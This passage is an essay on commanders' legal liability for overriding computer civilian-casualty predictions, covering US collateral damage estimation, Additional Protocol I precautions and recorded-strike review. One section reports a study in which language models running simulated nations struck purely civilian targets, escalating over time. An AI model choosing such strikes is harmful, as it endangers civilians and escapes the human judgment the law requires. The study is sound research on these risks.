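# Commander liability for overriding a computer's civilian-casualty prediction, and the review of recorded combat decisions in hindsight

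## What is the dilemma, and which rules of war does it involve?

Before an air strike, military planners can use a computer model to estimate how many civilians the attack would kill or injure. They can compare predictions for several options, such as a smaller bomb, a later hour or another direction of approach. The commander then chooses, and sometimes picks an option with more predicted civilian casualties than another. Whether a commander can be to blame for overriding the prediction in this way is a question for international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, and for criminal law and morality. A related worry is that drones and other unmanned systems record much of what they observe, so an investigator can spend weeks replaying a choice that the commander made in seconds.

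In *Technology* (1999), Charles Dunlap, a colonel and lawyer in the US Air Force, imagined a decision-maker who picks a course of action even though a computer model predicts fewer civilian casualties from another available option. He asked whether leaders are "legally or morally obliged to follow the model".

### The question about the model

The question grew out of a proposal by Dunlap concerning attacks on systems that soldiers and civilians share, such as electricity grids and communications networks. Few people may die in the strike itself, but many may suffer later when essential services fail, and commanders needed a way to foresee that harm. Planners at US Strategic Command could already project how many people a nuclear strike would kill or injure, based on the weapon, the target and the method of delivery. Dunlap suggested that similar tools could cover conventional attacks.

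But a commander who has such a tool also has to answer for its output. Attackers have a duty to take "all feasible precautions" against civilian casualties. If a computer calculates that one method of attack would minimise civilian deaths, has a commander who picks another failed to do everything feasible? And how would that commander defend a decision that went against "dispassionate computer logic"? Dunlap left these questions open, and conceded at the end of the essay that it had raised far more questions than it had solved.

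Dunlap nonetheless leans towards the commander. He wrote that models would probably improve, but that it was not clear they could ever replace a commander's judgment. War is nonlinear, meaning that small events can have outsized effects, and armies have often achieved results that no algorithm would have predicted. This argument is much stronger for predicting whether a strike will break an enemy's defence than for predicting how many people are asleep in the house next to the target. The essay's premise that computer processes are linear is also hard to defend now, since computers simulate nonlinear systems such as the weather every day. The argument still holds in a narrower form, because a model that counts only civilian casualties leaves out the military reasons for the attack, and somebody has to weigh those too.

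Practice ten years later was consistent with that view. Beard (2009), a former lawyer at the US Department of Defense, reported in *Law and War in the Virtual Era* that US commanders can and do consider more than the computer's results when they authorise attacks, because they cannot hand targeting decisions over to a machine altogether. The harder case is when a commander declines an option that the model plainly favours.

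Dunlap advised commanders who pick the option that looks worse for civilians to "capture the essence" of their rationale in writing at the time, because people increasingly treat a computer's report as more authoritative than a human analysis. His example of what can happen otherwise is Hiroshima. Nearly fifty years after the atomic bombings, critics used rough wartime casualty estimates to argue that an invasion of Japan would have killed fewer people.

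Dunlap also saw that a new tool can raise the standard for everyone who owns it. In 1999 the accepted view was that states had no general duty to use precision-guided bombs and that commanders could consider their price, which was on average about fifteen times that of unguided bombs. Yet if the world came to see every failure to use precision-guided bombs as a decision to kill civilians, international law might one day require states that could afford them to use them. Casualty models could plausibly change in the same way, from an optional aid to something a careful commander has to consult.

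### The worry about recordings

The concern about reviewing recorded decisions in hindsight developed more gradually, and the early texts contain only parts of it. Dunlap's essay discusses the later dispute over Hiroshima and repeats a warning from the defence analyst David Alberts that subordinates who can see the larger picture will second-guess their superiors, but neither passage is about recordings. The essay is a shorter version of a monograph, Dunlap (1999), in *Technology and the 21st Century Battlefield*. The monograph's introduction explains that later judgment matters even to a commander who broke no rule, because an action that is lawful and moral in the technical sense can still lose a democracy the public support it needs to fight if people believe it is waging the war inhumanely.

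Video became part of the review of combat decisions during the Kosovo war, NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. Beard quotes the commander of US Air Forces in Europe, who described a young pilot whose bomb is in the air while a tape runs in the cockpit. Within about an hour of the flight, the general said, "that tape is going to be graded" by him, by NATO's supreme commander and probably by the president of the United States. He was talking about the pressure on the pilot and did not discuss whether the grading would be fair.

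By 2009 there was far more combat footage to watch, including several thousand online clips from Iraq and Afghanistan, many of them filmed by drones. Somebody had set one, of a missile throwing bodies into the air, to a pop song. *Wired for War* (Singer, 2009) describes the spread of military robots, and in a February 2009 talk on the book, Singer, a defence analyst, said that unmanned systems "record everything that they see". Singer complained that the public watches only a highlight reel, without the context, the strategy or the training. The worry about official investigators is nearly the opposite, since they may have hours of footage and as long as they need to study it.

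Beard came closer to that situation, writing that lawyers, planners and commanders now had to think about the video record an attack would create before they approved it, above all where civilians were at risk. Beard mostly welcomed this, because footage lets outsiders judge for themselves whether an attack was lawful. The pessimistic version also depends on the claim that a reviewer who knows how the attack ended will find obvious what was not obvious at the time. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and neither Singer nor Beard tested for it.

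There was already evidence, though, that people misread drone video even as they watch it live. *Tactical Generals* (Singer 2009) recounts Operation Anaconda, a 2002 battle in Afghanistan that generals followed on screens in the United States. Watching al-Qaeda fighters cross a mountain, American commanders mistook them for American troops because the plan had put American troops there. An officer in the battle complained that the video drew commanders' attention to whatever the drone was filming, while more important things often happened elsewhere. The episode shows that viewers have to interpret video, but it does not prove hindsight bias, because these viewers did not know the outcome.

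### The three targeting rules

The main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States is not a party to it but, as Beard notes, accepts many of its most important provisions as customary law, which binds states through their general practice rather than by treaty.

*Distinction* governs what an attacker may aim at. The target must be a military objective, and nobody may target civilians on purpose.

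*Proportionality* limits attacks on lawful targets. An attack is illegal if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule therefore allows some civilian deaths, but it does not specify how many a given military advantage can justify. Legality depends on the harm and advantage the attacker could expect beforehand, so the number of deaths counted later does not settle whether the attack was legal. A casualty prediction can help estimate the expected civilian harm, but not the military advantage.

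*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take even against a lawful target. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods with the aim of avoiding or minimising civilian harm. They must not launch a disproportionate attack, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. NATO takes "feasible" to mean practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including those that affect the success of the operation.

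In an invented example, a commander wants to destroy an ammunition store. The model predicts six civilian deaths from an attack at noon and two from an attack at midnight. If the store is important enough, both attacks may be proportionate. The duty to take precautions still requires the commander to compare them and consider whether the attack could wait until midnight or whether the enemy would have moved the ammunition by then. Dunlap's question is mostly about this third rule. Under a legal principle called the Rendulic rule, the answer depends on the facts as they appeared to the commander at the time.

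Commanders will often plead lack of time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, accepts that feasibility varies with operational constraints. But it argues that a military that chooses an AI-enabled method of attack that leaves little time to check targets cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse. This rule is not explicit in the treaty. It is an advocacy organisation's reading, but a reasonable one, because otherwise a military could reduce the care it owes civilians by attacking faster.

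### Who decides, and with what machines

Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". For this purpose, a commander is anyone of any rank who does either. Beard notes that some governments feared the wording would put a heavy burden on junior officers who are not always able to make such decisions.

Technology has moved combat decisions both down and up the ranks. A corporal can now call in the kind of air strike that a colonel once directed. Singer also describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching live video of a compound, saw armed men come and go, ordered the strike and even chose the size of the bomb. The general expected to be held accountable if the strike went wrong and wanted to make sure personally that it went right. During one battle in Iraq, four generals told a battalion commander where to position his units. When several people shape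 one attack, an investigator must first establish who decided.

The software is a decision-support system, a program that gives a human decision-maker predictions, rankings or recommendations. Some of these programs only estimate the damage from a particular bomb, while others propose targets. Human Rights Watch notes that in the US-led campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces reportedly used Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that incorporates Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help select munitions. The organisation fears that commanders will defer to the software even when it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. Dunlap had the opposite concern, that a commander who departs from the computer's prediction will have to explain why.

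Unmanned systems are aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels with nobody aboard. People control them remotely, or they run partly on their own. The Predator, the drone in many of the early cases, could stay up for about twenty-four hours (Singer, 2009, *Military Robots and the Laws of War*), and its crew could sit in Nevada while it flew over Iraq. It carried a daylight camera, an infrared camera for the night and a radar that worked through cloud and smoke. The sensors used to find a target also record the attack.

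### Four kinds of blame

"Can the commander be blamed?" runs together questions that different people answer by different tests.

A *breach of IHL by a state* occurs when its armed forces fail to meet the state's obligations, for instance by skipping a feasible precaution. The state is responsible for the breach. A *war crime* is an offence for which an individual is criminally responsible. Beard points out that a commander can commit one by launching a disproportionate attack, but a prosecutor must also prove a mental element, such as knowledge of what the attack would do. A careless mistake may therefore put the state in breach without anyone being guilty of a war crime.

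*Military discipline* has its own grounds for punishment. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot over Afghanistan saw flashes on the ground, believed that insurgents were firing, and dropped a 500-pound bomb without the required permission. The flashes came from Canadian troops on a night exercise, and the bomb killed four of them and wounded eight. The pilot blamed the fog of war, but Singer recounts that the hearings ended in a finding of dereliction of duty. Because the victims were allied soldiers, the case did not depend on the rules that protect civilians. Similarly, a commander who overrides a prediction without the sign-off that standing orders require could be punished for that alone, even if the attack was lawful.

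*Moral or public blame* does not require a legal finding. The two can also differ, since the public may criticize a commander who doesn't deserve it or fail to criticize one who does.

A strike from the Kosovo war shows how far the answers can diverge. On 12 April 1999 an American F-15E fired two guided missiles at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A passenger train moved onto the bridge moments before the first one hit. The crew then aimed the second at the other end of the bridge, and it struck the train as well. Many passengers died, which caused outrage abroad. A committee in the prosecutor's office of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed the attack. According to Beard, it found that the bridge was a legitimate target and that the crew had not aimed at the train. Its members disagreed about the second missile but could not find the recklessness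 needed to justify a criminal investigation. That conclusion concerned individual guilt, so one can still argue that firing again was a failure of precaution.

NATO had meanwhile released the video from the bomb's camera to support its account. It clearly shows the train approaching the bridge. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, reminded reporters that they had a much better view than the person guiding the bomb, who had only a five-inch screen.

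## What does a casualty prediction tell a commander, and how far can it be trusted?

A commander may be given any of three different things as a prediction. The first is an estimate of the civilian harm from a single strike, which US forces produce by a standard method. The second is a simulation that runs whole plans of attack and compares the results, which is closer to what Dunlap imagined. The third and newest is a recommendation from a machine-learning system, perhaps a language model, which may propose a target or a weapon without predicting casualties. The estimate for a single strike is by far the best documented.

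### From target to estimate

US forces call the standard procedure collateral damage estimation. The fullest public description is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for all the US armed services. A newer version dates from July 2024, but analysts still learn the same five levels of analysis, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026). The course lasts five days, and NATO, Canadian, French, Australian and Dutch schools use the same materials. Software makes the work faster, but the method is a set of tables and rules that a trained person can apply by hand, and students may take the practical exam with a calculator.

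The procedure continues only if someone has positively identified the target and the rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when it may fire, allow the attack. The analyst then outlines the target on an image and checks whether civilians also use it.

The next step is to estimate the weapon's effects. Published tables list each weapon's *collateral effects radius*, the distance within which the risk to civilians is above a set limit. The radius accounts for blast, fragments and how far the weapon is likely to miss. Suppose 90 percent of bombs land within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and 90 percent of target coordinates are within 8 metres of the true position. The method combines the two errors as √(6² + 8²), which gives 10 metres.

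The analyst draws the radius around the target and looks for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst stops. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where the assumptions are more specific. Level 1 uses one radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. Level 2 assumes a precision-guided weapon, and Level 3 considers the particular weapon and fuze. At Level 4, the bomb usually has to explode inside the target or underground, so that walls or earth absorb the fragments.

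Up to this point the commander has only a rating and a list of conditions, not a casualty figure. A "low" rating still allows some risk. At the first three levels, it means a person standing unprotected in the open, outside the radius, has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. At Level 4, it means the blast should do less than 1 percent structural damage to neighbouring buildings.

Analysts estimate the number of casualties only at Level 5. They go that far when civilian buildings remain inside the radius despite every restriction, and whenever civilians also use the target. They work from tables of population density and casualty factors for different types of weapon, and can replace the standard density with better intelligence about who is there. The time of day can change the estimate greatly. In a teaching example, Van Hoofstat (2017) gives a headquarters an estimate of 250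 casualties by day and 12 by night, with the instruction "Night time attack only".

Analysts can also lower the estimate by delaying the fuze, shifting the aimpoint, choosing a direction of approach that throws fragments away from houses, or taking account of a wall that would shield people. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff consider the risk to civilians alongside the risks to the mission and to friendly forces, and they accept that each added restriction can increase those other two risks. They make the recommended direction of approach optional for precision-guided weapons, since enemy air defences may make it impractical. The procedure therefore provides for declining the option with the lowest estimate, at least in this instance.

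The French military's joint doctrine centre, CICDE, similarly presents the method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework" in *Estimation des dommages collatéraux* (2014). US Joint Staff slides from 2009 also place the estimate alongside the commander's own analysis of proportionality.

### Who has to approve

The estimate also helps determine who may authorise the strike. Under the 2015 instruction, the rules of engagement set a cutoff for expected civilian casualties. A target whose estimate is above the cutoff becomes "5-High", and the decision moves up the chain of command.

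The best-known cutoff comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Computer Modelling in Collateral Damage*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprints parts of a Human Rights Watch investigation of the war. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to approve in person every target with an estimate of more than thirty civilian casualties, a term that normally includes the injured as well as the dead. A senior official at US Central Command, which ran the war, told the investigators that planners listed 24 to 28 targets with high estimates and briefed President George W. Bush on them. US forces hit twenty of them.

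So the cutoff required a more senior person to review the attack, but it did not forbid the attack or determine whether it was legal. An attack with an estimate of 29 could be disproportionate if the target had little military value, and one with an estimate of 31 could be lawful.

Cutoffs also change with policy. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a reported cutoff of 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. During the war in Gaza, Israeli forces reportedly raised the number of civilian casualties they would accept for each high-level Hamas operative from one to 15, according to *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025). US doctrine dropped numerical cutoffs in 2018, according to a Defense Daily article on whether to bring them back. Sarah Holewinski, then Washington director of Human Rights Watch, told the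 publication that a number was critical because it forces a conversation, before a campaign begins, about how much civilian harm is acceptable.

### How far one assumption can move the answer

The official tables are more refined than the following invented example, but the basic arithmetic is easy to follow:

expected deaths = area affected × people per unit of area × share of them killed

A weapon that endangers everyone within 50 metres covers a circle of about 7,850 square metres. In a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre, about 79 people would be inside it. If a tenth of them die, the estimate is about 8 deaths.

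If the density is actually 5,000 people per square kilometre, the estimate falls to 4 deaths, and at 20,000 it rises to 16. The radius matters even more because the area grows with its square, so using 60 metres instead of 50 raises the estimate from 8 to 11. The share killed is also uncertain. If both the density and the share could be half or double the assumed values, the estimate ranges from 2 deaths to 31. In 2003, a prediction of 31 deaths would by itself have sent the strike to Rumsfeld for approval, while a much more junior officer might have approved a strike predicted to kill 2.

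Real analysts have this kind of discretion. When the buildings near a target differ in strength, the Joint Chiefs of Staff let the analyst either treat them all as the weakest or assess each one separately. The first method is quicker but can produce a higher casualty estimate. Two competent analysts can therefore follow the rules and give the commander different numbers, which is why the Joint Chiefs' instruction requires analysts to brief the commander on their assumptions and record those assumptions in the target's file.

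An estimate of 8 is also an average. People gather in households, shops and queues, so the strike might kill nobody or twenty people. Neither result alone would show that the estimate was bad.

For judging an override, however, the comparison between options matters more than any single figure, and it can be sound even when the figures are inaccurate. Suppose the commander could use a smaller bomb with a radius of 35 metres. It affects about half the area, so it kills about half as many people. That means 4 deaths instead of 8 if the population tables are right, or 8 instead of 16 if the district is twice as crowded as they suggest. The smaller bomb kills fewer people in both cases, so a commander who rejects it can hardly defend the choice by pointing to doubts about the population. Choosing between noon and midnight is different, because that comparison depends entirely on how many people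 are present at each hour, and an inaccurate population table can reverse it.

### What the estimate leaves out

These calculations all assume that the target is what the planners think it is. If they have mistaken a family home for a command post, the estimate may include the neighbours but not the family. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, a risk that the calculation largely leaves out.

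Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, looked for the causes of civilian harm in thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. In one, a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong place and hit civilians and friendly troops. In others, forces failed to notice civilians in the area of fire. A better blast model would not have prevented either kind of mistake.

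The US method also excludes people whose presence cannot be predicted with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and passing cars. The train that moved onto the Grdelica bridge was such a case, though a timetable might have made it foreseeable. The method does not account for weapons that malfunction or crews that change tactics on the spot, either. These omissions could matter a great deal against a technically advanced enemy. A US defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Chinese jamming and spoofing could make weapons meant for military targets hit civilians.

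The prediction also excludes secondary explosions, because nobody can consistently predict how a weapons cache or fuel tank will explode. In the invented example of the ammunition store, the ammunition might be the largest danger to the neighbours, but neither the noon nor the midnight figure would include it.

Old data can also make an estimate unreliable. If the image of the target is more than 90 days old, the analyst has to tell the commander about the added risk. Lists of protected sites also go out of date.

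Casualty estimates mostly leave out long-term harm. Specialist agencies can model floods from a broken dam or the spread of toxic chemicals, and analysts can add those results to the estimate. But the standard calculation covers only the weapon's effects on people nearby. It doesn't include what happens to a hospital after weeks without electricity, which is the kind of harm that led Dunlap to propose casualty models. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which works to reduce civilian harm, suggested to Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could model damage to critical infrastructure more accurately, so this problem seems to be unsolved.

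Some attacks have no formal estimate. The US procedure does not require one for tank guns or for most aircraft cannon and rockets. When a target appears suddenly, a forward observer or an aircrew can make a "field" estimate, often by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded version of the method and want it recorded for later review.

### Predicted and actual deaths

A proper test of accuracy would compare the estimate for each of several hundred strikes with a count of the dead made on site. The public evidence falls far short of that.

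Counting civilian deaths has been the weak point. *Chasing Success* (Sewall 2016) describes how US Air Force analysts tried in 2009 to learn why air strikes in Afghanistan were killing civilians. They found that the military had not systematically collected information on civilian deaths, so they asked Human Rights Watch for its data. They matched 25 incidents between January 2006 and July 2008 with 64 US air strikes. Attacks on buildings had a noticeably higher rate of civilian casualties, presumably because nobody can see who is inside. The analysts were studying causes and did not compare deaths with predictions. Because they started with incidents in which civilians had been harmed, they could not have shown how often a low estimate was right.

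Human Rights Watch's investigation of the 2003 air war allows a rougher comparison. After a month in Iraq, it found that strikes on preplanned targets, which had thorough estimates, mostly did little harm to civilians. The major exception was a series of hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders. A Defense Department source said that Central Command had not made adequate estimates for all of these because it believed it had no time. Human Rights Watch concluded that the haste had contributed to excessive civilian casualties.

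That is some evidence that careful estimation helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the estimate. Most of the preplanned targets were in places closed to civilians, and US forces attacked all of them with precision-guided weapons. Those strikes would probably have been safer for civilians even if nobody had run the model.

A rigorous procedure for predicting casualties can still give wrong numbers. Supporters of the US procedure usually point to how thorough it is, and they may well be right. McNeal's *Guest Post*, a summary of a law professor's research on US practice, argues that commentators have overlooked the rigorous steps US forces follow to avoid civilian casualties. The Defense Department has told Defense Daily that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes.

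It is unclear whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. The tables round each radius up, which raises the estimates, but they also exclude passers-by and malfunctions, which lowers them. Defense Daily quotes an argument for checking that correcting systematically high estimates would give commanders more freedom to act, while correcting low ones would remove an error that endangers civilians.

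### Simulations of whole plans

Simulating a campaign is much harder than estimating one explosion, because the result depends on what the enemy does next. *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), a paper from the research organisation RAND, is the classic critique. It covers models of battles between armies, not civilian deaths. Davis and Blumenthal had built and used such models themselves. The paper is 35 years old, so it is evidence of how military modelling can go wrong, not of the quality of any current program.

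They complained that the Pentagon spent heavily on computers and networks but very little on checking the models against real combat. Detailed models often predicted losses far higher than any in history. Military organisations sometimes accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. In 1989, estimates of the minimum number of divisions NATO needed ranged from 15 to 45, and at first the people presenting them did not mention the disagreement.

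Officers could also learn false lessons from the models. Some war games underestimated the effect of surprise and rapid manoeuvre, so players learned that an attack fails without a large advantage in numbers. This supports Dunlap's doubts about predicting battles by algorithm. Davis and Blumenthal still wanted people to use models, but instead of treating them as "answer machines", to use them to explore what might happen and set out what nobody knows.

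In March 2025 the Pentagon gave a contract for Thunderforge, a new planning tool, to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. Drinkall describes it as a prototype that uses language models to draft operations plans and runs automated war games on different courses of action, with first use planned for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. There is still no public record of commanders routinely using a simulation to compare civilian deaths across whole campaign plans, the practice Dunlap's question assumes.

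### Recommendations from machine learning

A conventional estimate follows fixed rules, so the same inputs give the same answer and an analyst can trace how it was produced. Machine-learning systems build their own rules from training data. In the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the researcher Arthur Holland Michel explains that this may help with problems too messy for fixed rules but makes it harder to say why the system gave a particular answer. In its own comments on the report, the ICRC adds that such systems are more likely to fail in ways that testing did not reveal, and that an enemy will deliberately behave unlike the training data.

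In 2025 the US Air Force was already using a targeting application from Palantir with optional AI tools. It can search reports, photographs and social media for signs of civilians near a proposed target, and the user confirms or rejects what it finds. Palantir also offers a check for schools, hospitals and homes within a chosen radius. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the customer decides how wide the search is and which data it covers. These tools improve the inputs to an estimate and could help account for the passers-by that the standard method leaves out, but they do not forecast how many people will die.

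Some software goes further and recommends a course of action. In June 2025 an Air Force squadron in Nevada tested an AI tool that gave targeting teams recommendations in real time. The 2026 reports about Maven in the Iran campaign are evidence of wartime use, but they do not show that a language model produced casualty predictions.

Drinkall tested what language models choose to do when they control nations in a crisis. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 were tested in 90 simulated crises, 30 for each model. In each crisis, six copies of one model played six invented nations for 14 turns. Each nation could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, including diplomacy and strikes on military, civilian and dual-use targets. Dual-use targets, such as power stations and railways, serve both soldiers and civilians.

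All three models attacked purely civilian targets in some runs. Llama 3.1 did so in about two thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. Llama averaged 3.5 such attacks per run, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini 0.9, though only the difference between the Llama and Gemini averages was statistically reliable.

Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty value, based on the average of three real attacks on similar places. A bridge counted as 5 and a residential city as 221. As the crisis went on, the average value of the targets chosen across all the models rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

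These results are a reason for caution about letting a model choose targets, but the experiment did not test whether a model could predict casualties, because Drinkall assigned the casualty values. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and no human players faced the same scenarios for comparison. All three models are now old, and none was adapted for military use. The finding most likely to last is that different models behaved very differently in identical situations, so a recommendation can depend on which company's model the military bought.

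### Does a number mislead?

Critics of quantified judgment argue that a figure such as "8" looks more exact than the guesses behind it. Once the estimate is below the cutoff, staff may stop looking for a safer way to strike, although the duty to minimise harm applies whatever the number. The figure also covers only the civilian-harm side of proportionality.

More complex systems make this worse if they combine several analyses into one recommendation, because the commander must then approve or reject the whole without seeing which step was doubtful. The ICRC accepts that computer tools may inform legal decisions, but doubts that relying on a single output would satisfy the obligation to assess all the available information.

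People also make mistakes without a model, as the generals watching Operation Anaconda did. Tired and frightened people judge badly, and Holland Michel reports that supporters of decision-support systems value them partly because the systems are consistent and may correct for stress and human bias. A commander who refuses to use a model's estimate still has to guess how many people are in the building, and that guess is harder for anyone else to check.

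People can also judge well unaided. Houston Cantwell, a retired US Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about escorting an army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010. The convoy came under fire from a town, and the rules allowed Cantwell to bomb the buildings the fire was coming from. He and the other pilot held back because their 500-pound bombs would have destroyed nearby houses, and the enemy fire did not seem to be killing anyone. Fifteen minutes later, a gunship with more suitable weapons arrived and destroyed the firing positions. The pilots had relied partly on a rough casualty estimate, but they also judged that the convoy could wait, which they could not have learned from a count of civilians near the target.

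The reply is strongest for the single-strike estimate, because its radii are based on weapon tests and an analyst can list its assumptions. It is weaker for simulations of whole campaigns, and weaker still for a language model's recommendation if nobody can reconstruct the reasons for it. Even for a single strike, a commander would learn more from "probably 8, but anywhere from 2 to 31, mostly because we are unsure how many people are home" than from "8" alone.

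## Must a commander choose the option with the lowest predicted civilian deaths?

A commander wants to destroy an enemy rocket launcher that stands between apartment buildings. The model predicts 4 civilian deaths for option A, a small guided bomb, and 9 for option B, a larger one. The launcher is important enough that even 9 deaths would not be excessive, so both options satisfy the proportionality rule. The commander prefers B. Whether using B is lawful depends on the duty to take precautions, and above all on the meaning of "feasible".

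### The two rules on choosing the less harmful option

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I has one rule about how to attack and another about what to attack.

A commander deciding how to attack must take feasible precautions in choosing means and methods. Means are weapons and the equipment they need to work, and methods are the ways of using them. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) gives examples from practice. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in German-occupied countries when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to approach city bridges from a direction that would make stray bombs fall in the river rather than on houses. Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, insists that the rule is binding, not just encouragement to good practice. It governs the choice between A and B because both plans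 aim at the same launcher.

When several military targets offer a similar military advantage, the rule on what to attack requires the attacker to select the one likely to put civilians in least danger. If cutting telephone lines in the countryside would disrupt enemy communications about as well as bombing an exchange in the city, the attacker has to cut the lines.

By 2014, 173 states had joined the Protocol, and the ICRC lists both rules as customary law. The United States, which has not joined, accepts the rule on how to attack but has been inconsistent about the rule on choosing targets. A US Air Force pamphlet from 1976, when states were still negotiating the Protocol, used the wording of both rules. According to *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (Sassòli and Quintin, 2014), the United States has reportedly insisted on other occasions that the duty to pick the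 least harmful target is not customary law. The paper concludes that the duty is customary law, at least for targets on land, and adds that computer simulation is making it easier to fulfil.

### What "feasible" means

A precaution can be physically possible without being feasible. Britain, Canada, France, Germany and several other states define "feasible" much as NATO does, but they expressly include "humanitarian and military considerations" among the circumstances to be considered. When Britain signed the Protocol, its declaration mentioned the success of military operations, which Quéguiner notes seemed to let attackers put their military interests first. Britain added humanitarian considerations to its definition when it ratified the Protocol.

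The United States prefers the word "practicable" and asks whether the commander's decision was reasonable. Sassòli and Quintin think that "feasible" demands more than "reasonable", but they concede that it is nearly impossible to tell from states' conduct in war which standard customary law requires. The difference in wording may matter less than it seems, because the US Department of Defense added a subsection on "feasible precautions" for verifying targets when it updated its Law of War Manual in July 2023.

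The British military manual gives commanders a more practical list of factors to consider, including the importance and urgency of the target, the intelligence about it, the accuracy of the available weapons, the weather, how close civilians are, and the risk to the attacker's own troops. A casualty prediction covers only some of these factors.

The risk to the attacker's own troops is the most disputed factor. Some scholars would count protecting them as part of the military advantage when judging proportionality. Sassòli and Quintin disagree, because the surest way to protect a pilot is not to attack at all. They accept that the risk can make a particular precaution impracticable, but this does not always free the commander to use the plan that is more dangerous to civilians. They quote the British military lawyer A. P. V. Rogers on aircrew who would have to fly dangerously low to identify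 a target. Rogers advises calling off the attack if skipping the check would put civilians in real danger and no friendly forces need immediate help.

### The argument for a duty to follow the model

The case for a duty to choose A has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The law requires the commander to minimise civilian harm.
2. The model identifies the option that minimises it.
3. That option is feasible.
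4. Therefore the law requires the commander to choose that option.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but all three need qualifying.

The first premise is flawed because the surest way to minimise civilian harm is to call off the attack, and Article 57 does not require every attacker to do that. An attacker may pursue the aim of a lawful attack but must reduce the harm done in achieving it. The attacker must also take care but need not guarantee a result. Quéguiner quotes the lawyer William Fenrick's summary that "persons acting in good faith may make mistakes".

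The rule covers injuries and damage to civilian property as well as deaths. Suppose plan A would kill 4 people and wreck the pumping station that supplies the district with water, while plan B would kill 9 and leave the station intact. The treaty contains no formula for weighing deaths against damage to property, so a ranking by deaths alone cannot show which plan does less harm.

The second premise assumes that the staff have given the model every option worth considering. They may have entered A and B but not the options of waiting until the launcher drives out of the neighbourhood or warning the residents. Article 57 requires an effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. Here a warning would probably let the launcher escape, but against a fixed target it might save more lives than switching to any other bomb.

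The prediction may also be wrong, and the commander may have information that the model lacks. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, argue that a commander must consider a system's output together with any other reasonably available information. If a scout has just watched forty people take shelter beside the aimpoint for option A, A is no longer the less harmful plan, and a commander who overrides the model by switching to B obeys the law.

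Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise, about how much military effectiveness an attacker must give up to spare civilians. In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, the law professor Margulies adopts the view that a precaution is not feasible if it reduces the military advantage of the attack. The law would then require Option A only if it worked as well as B. This gives commanders a clear rule, and it leaves the weighing of military gains against civilian lives to the proportionality rule.

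The strict view is hard to reconcile, though, with a definition of "feasible" that includes both humanitarian and military considerations. Suppose B has a 90 percent chance of success and A has 89 percent. Under the strict view, the commander may choose B, accepting five more predicted deaths for one percentage point. If "feasible" requires weighing the two, the commander would have to choose A. The weighing view fits the text better, but it leaves commanders unsure how large a military disadvantage justifies choosing the option with more predicted deaths.

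The argument supports only a narrower duty. If the information reasonably available shows that A would do less harm, and A is practicable without significant military disadvantage, the commander must choose A. A commander who chooses B needs a reason to believe that A would not be less harmful or would not be a practicable way to stop the launcher, and a general preference for human judgment over computers is not such a reason.

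### Four versions of the choice

*The two options offer an equal advantage.* A and B are equally likely to destroy the launcher, take the same time and expose the attacker to the same risk. The commander must choose A under both the strict view and the weighing view. Choosing B would breach the duty to take precautions, even though 9 deaths would be proportionate. Whether it would also be a crime depends on separate tests. If the two plans were aimed at different launchers of similar value, the rule on the choice of target would also require A, although the United States might deny that this rule binds it.

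*Option A is less likely to work.* In this case, A has a 60 percent chance of stopping the launcher and B has a 90 percent chance. On the strict view, A is not a feasible precaution, so the commander may use B. On the weighing view, the answer depends on what happens if the first bomb fails.

If the launcher is stuck where it is and there is time for a second strike, the commander has another option, which is to use A first and B only if A fails. Assume that the predictions for B stay the same after the first strike:

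expected deaths = 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.6

chance of success = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96

This plan has fewer expected deaths than B alone and a better chance of success, so choosing B alone is hard to defend even on the strict view. These estimates would change if survivors fled after the first bomb or rescuers ran towards the site.

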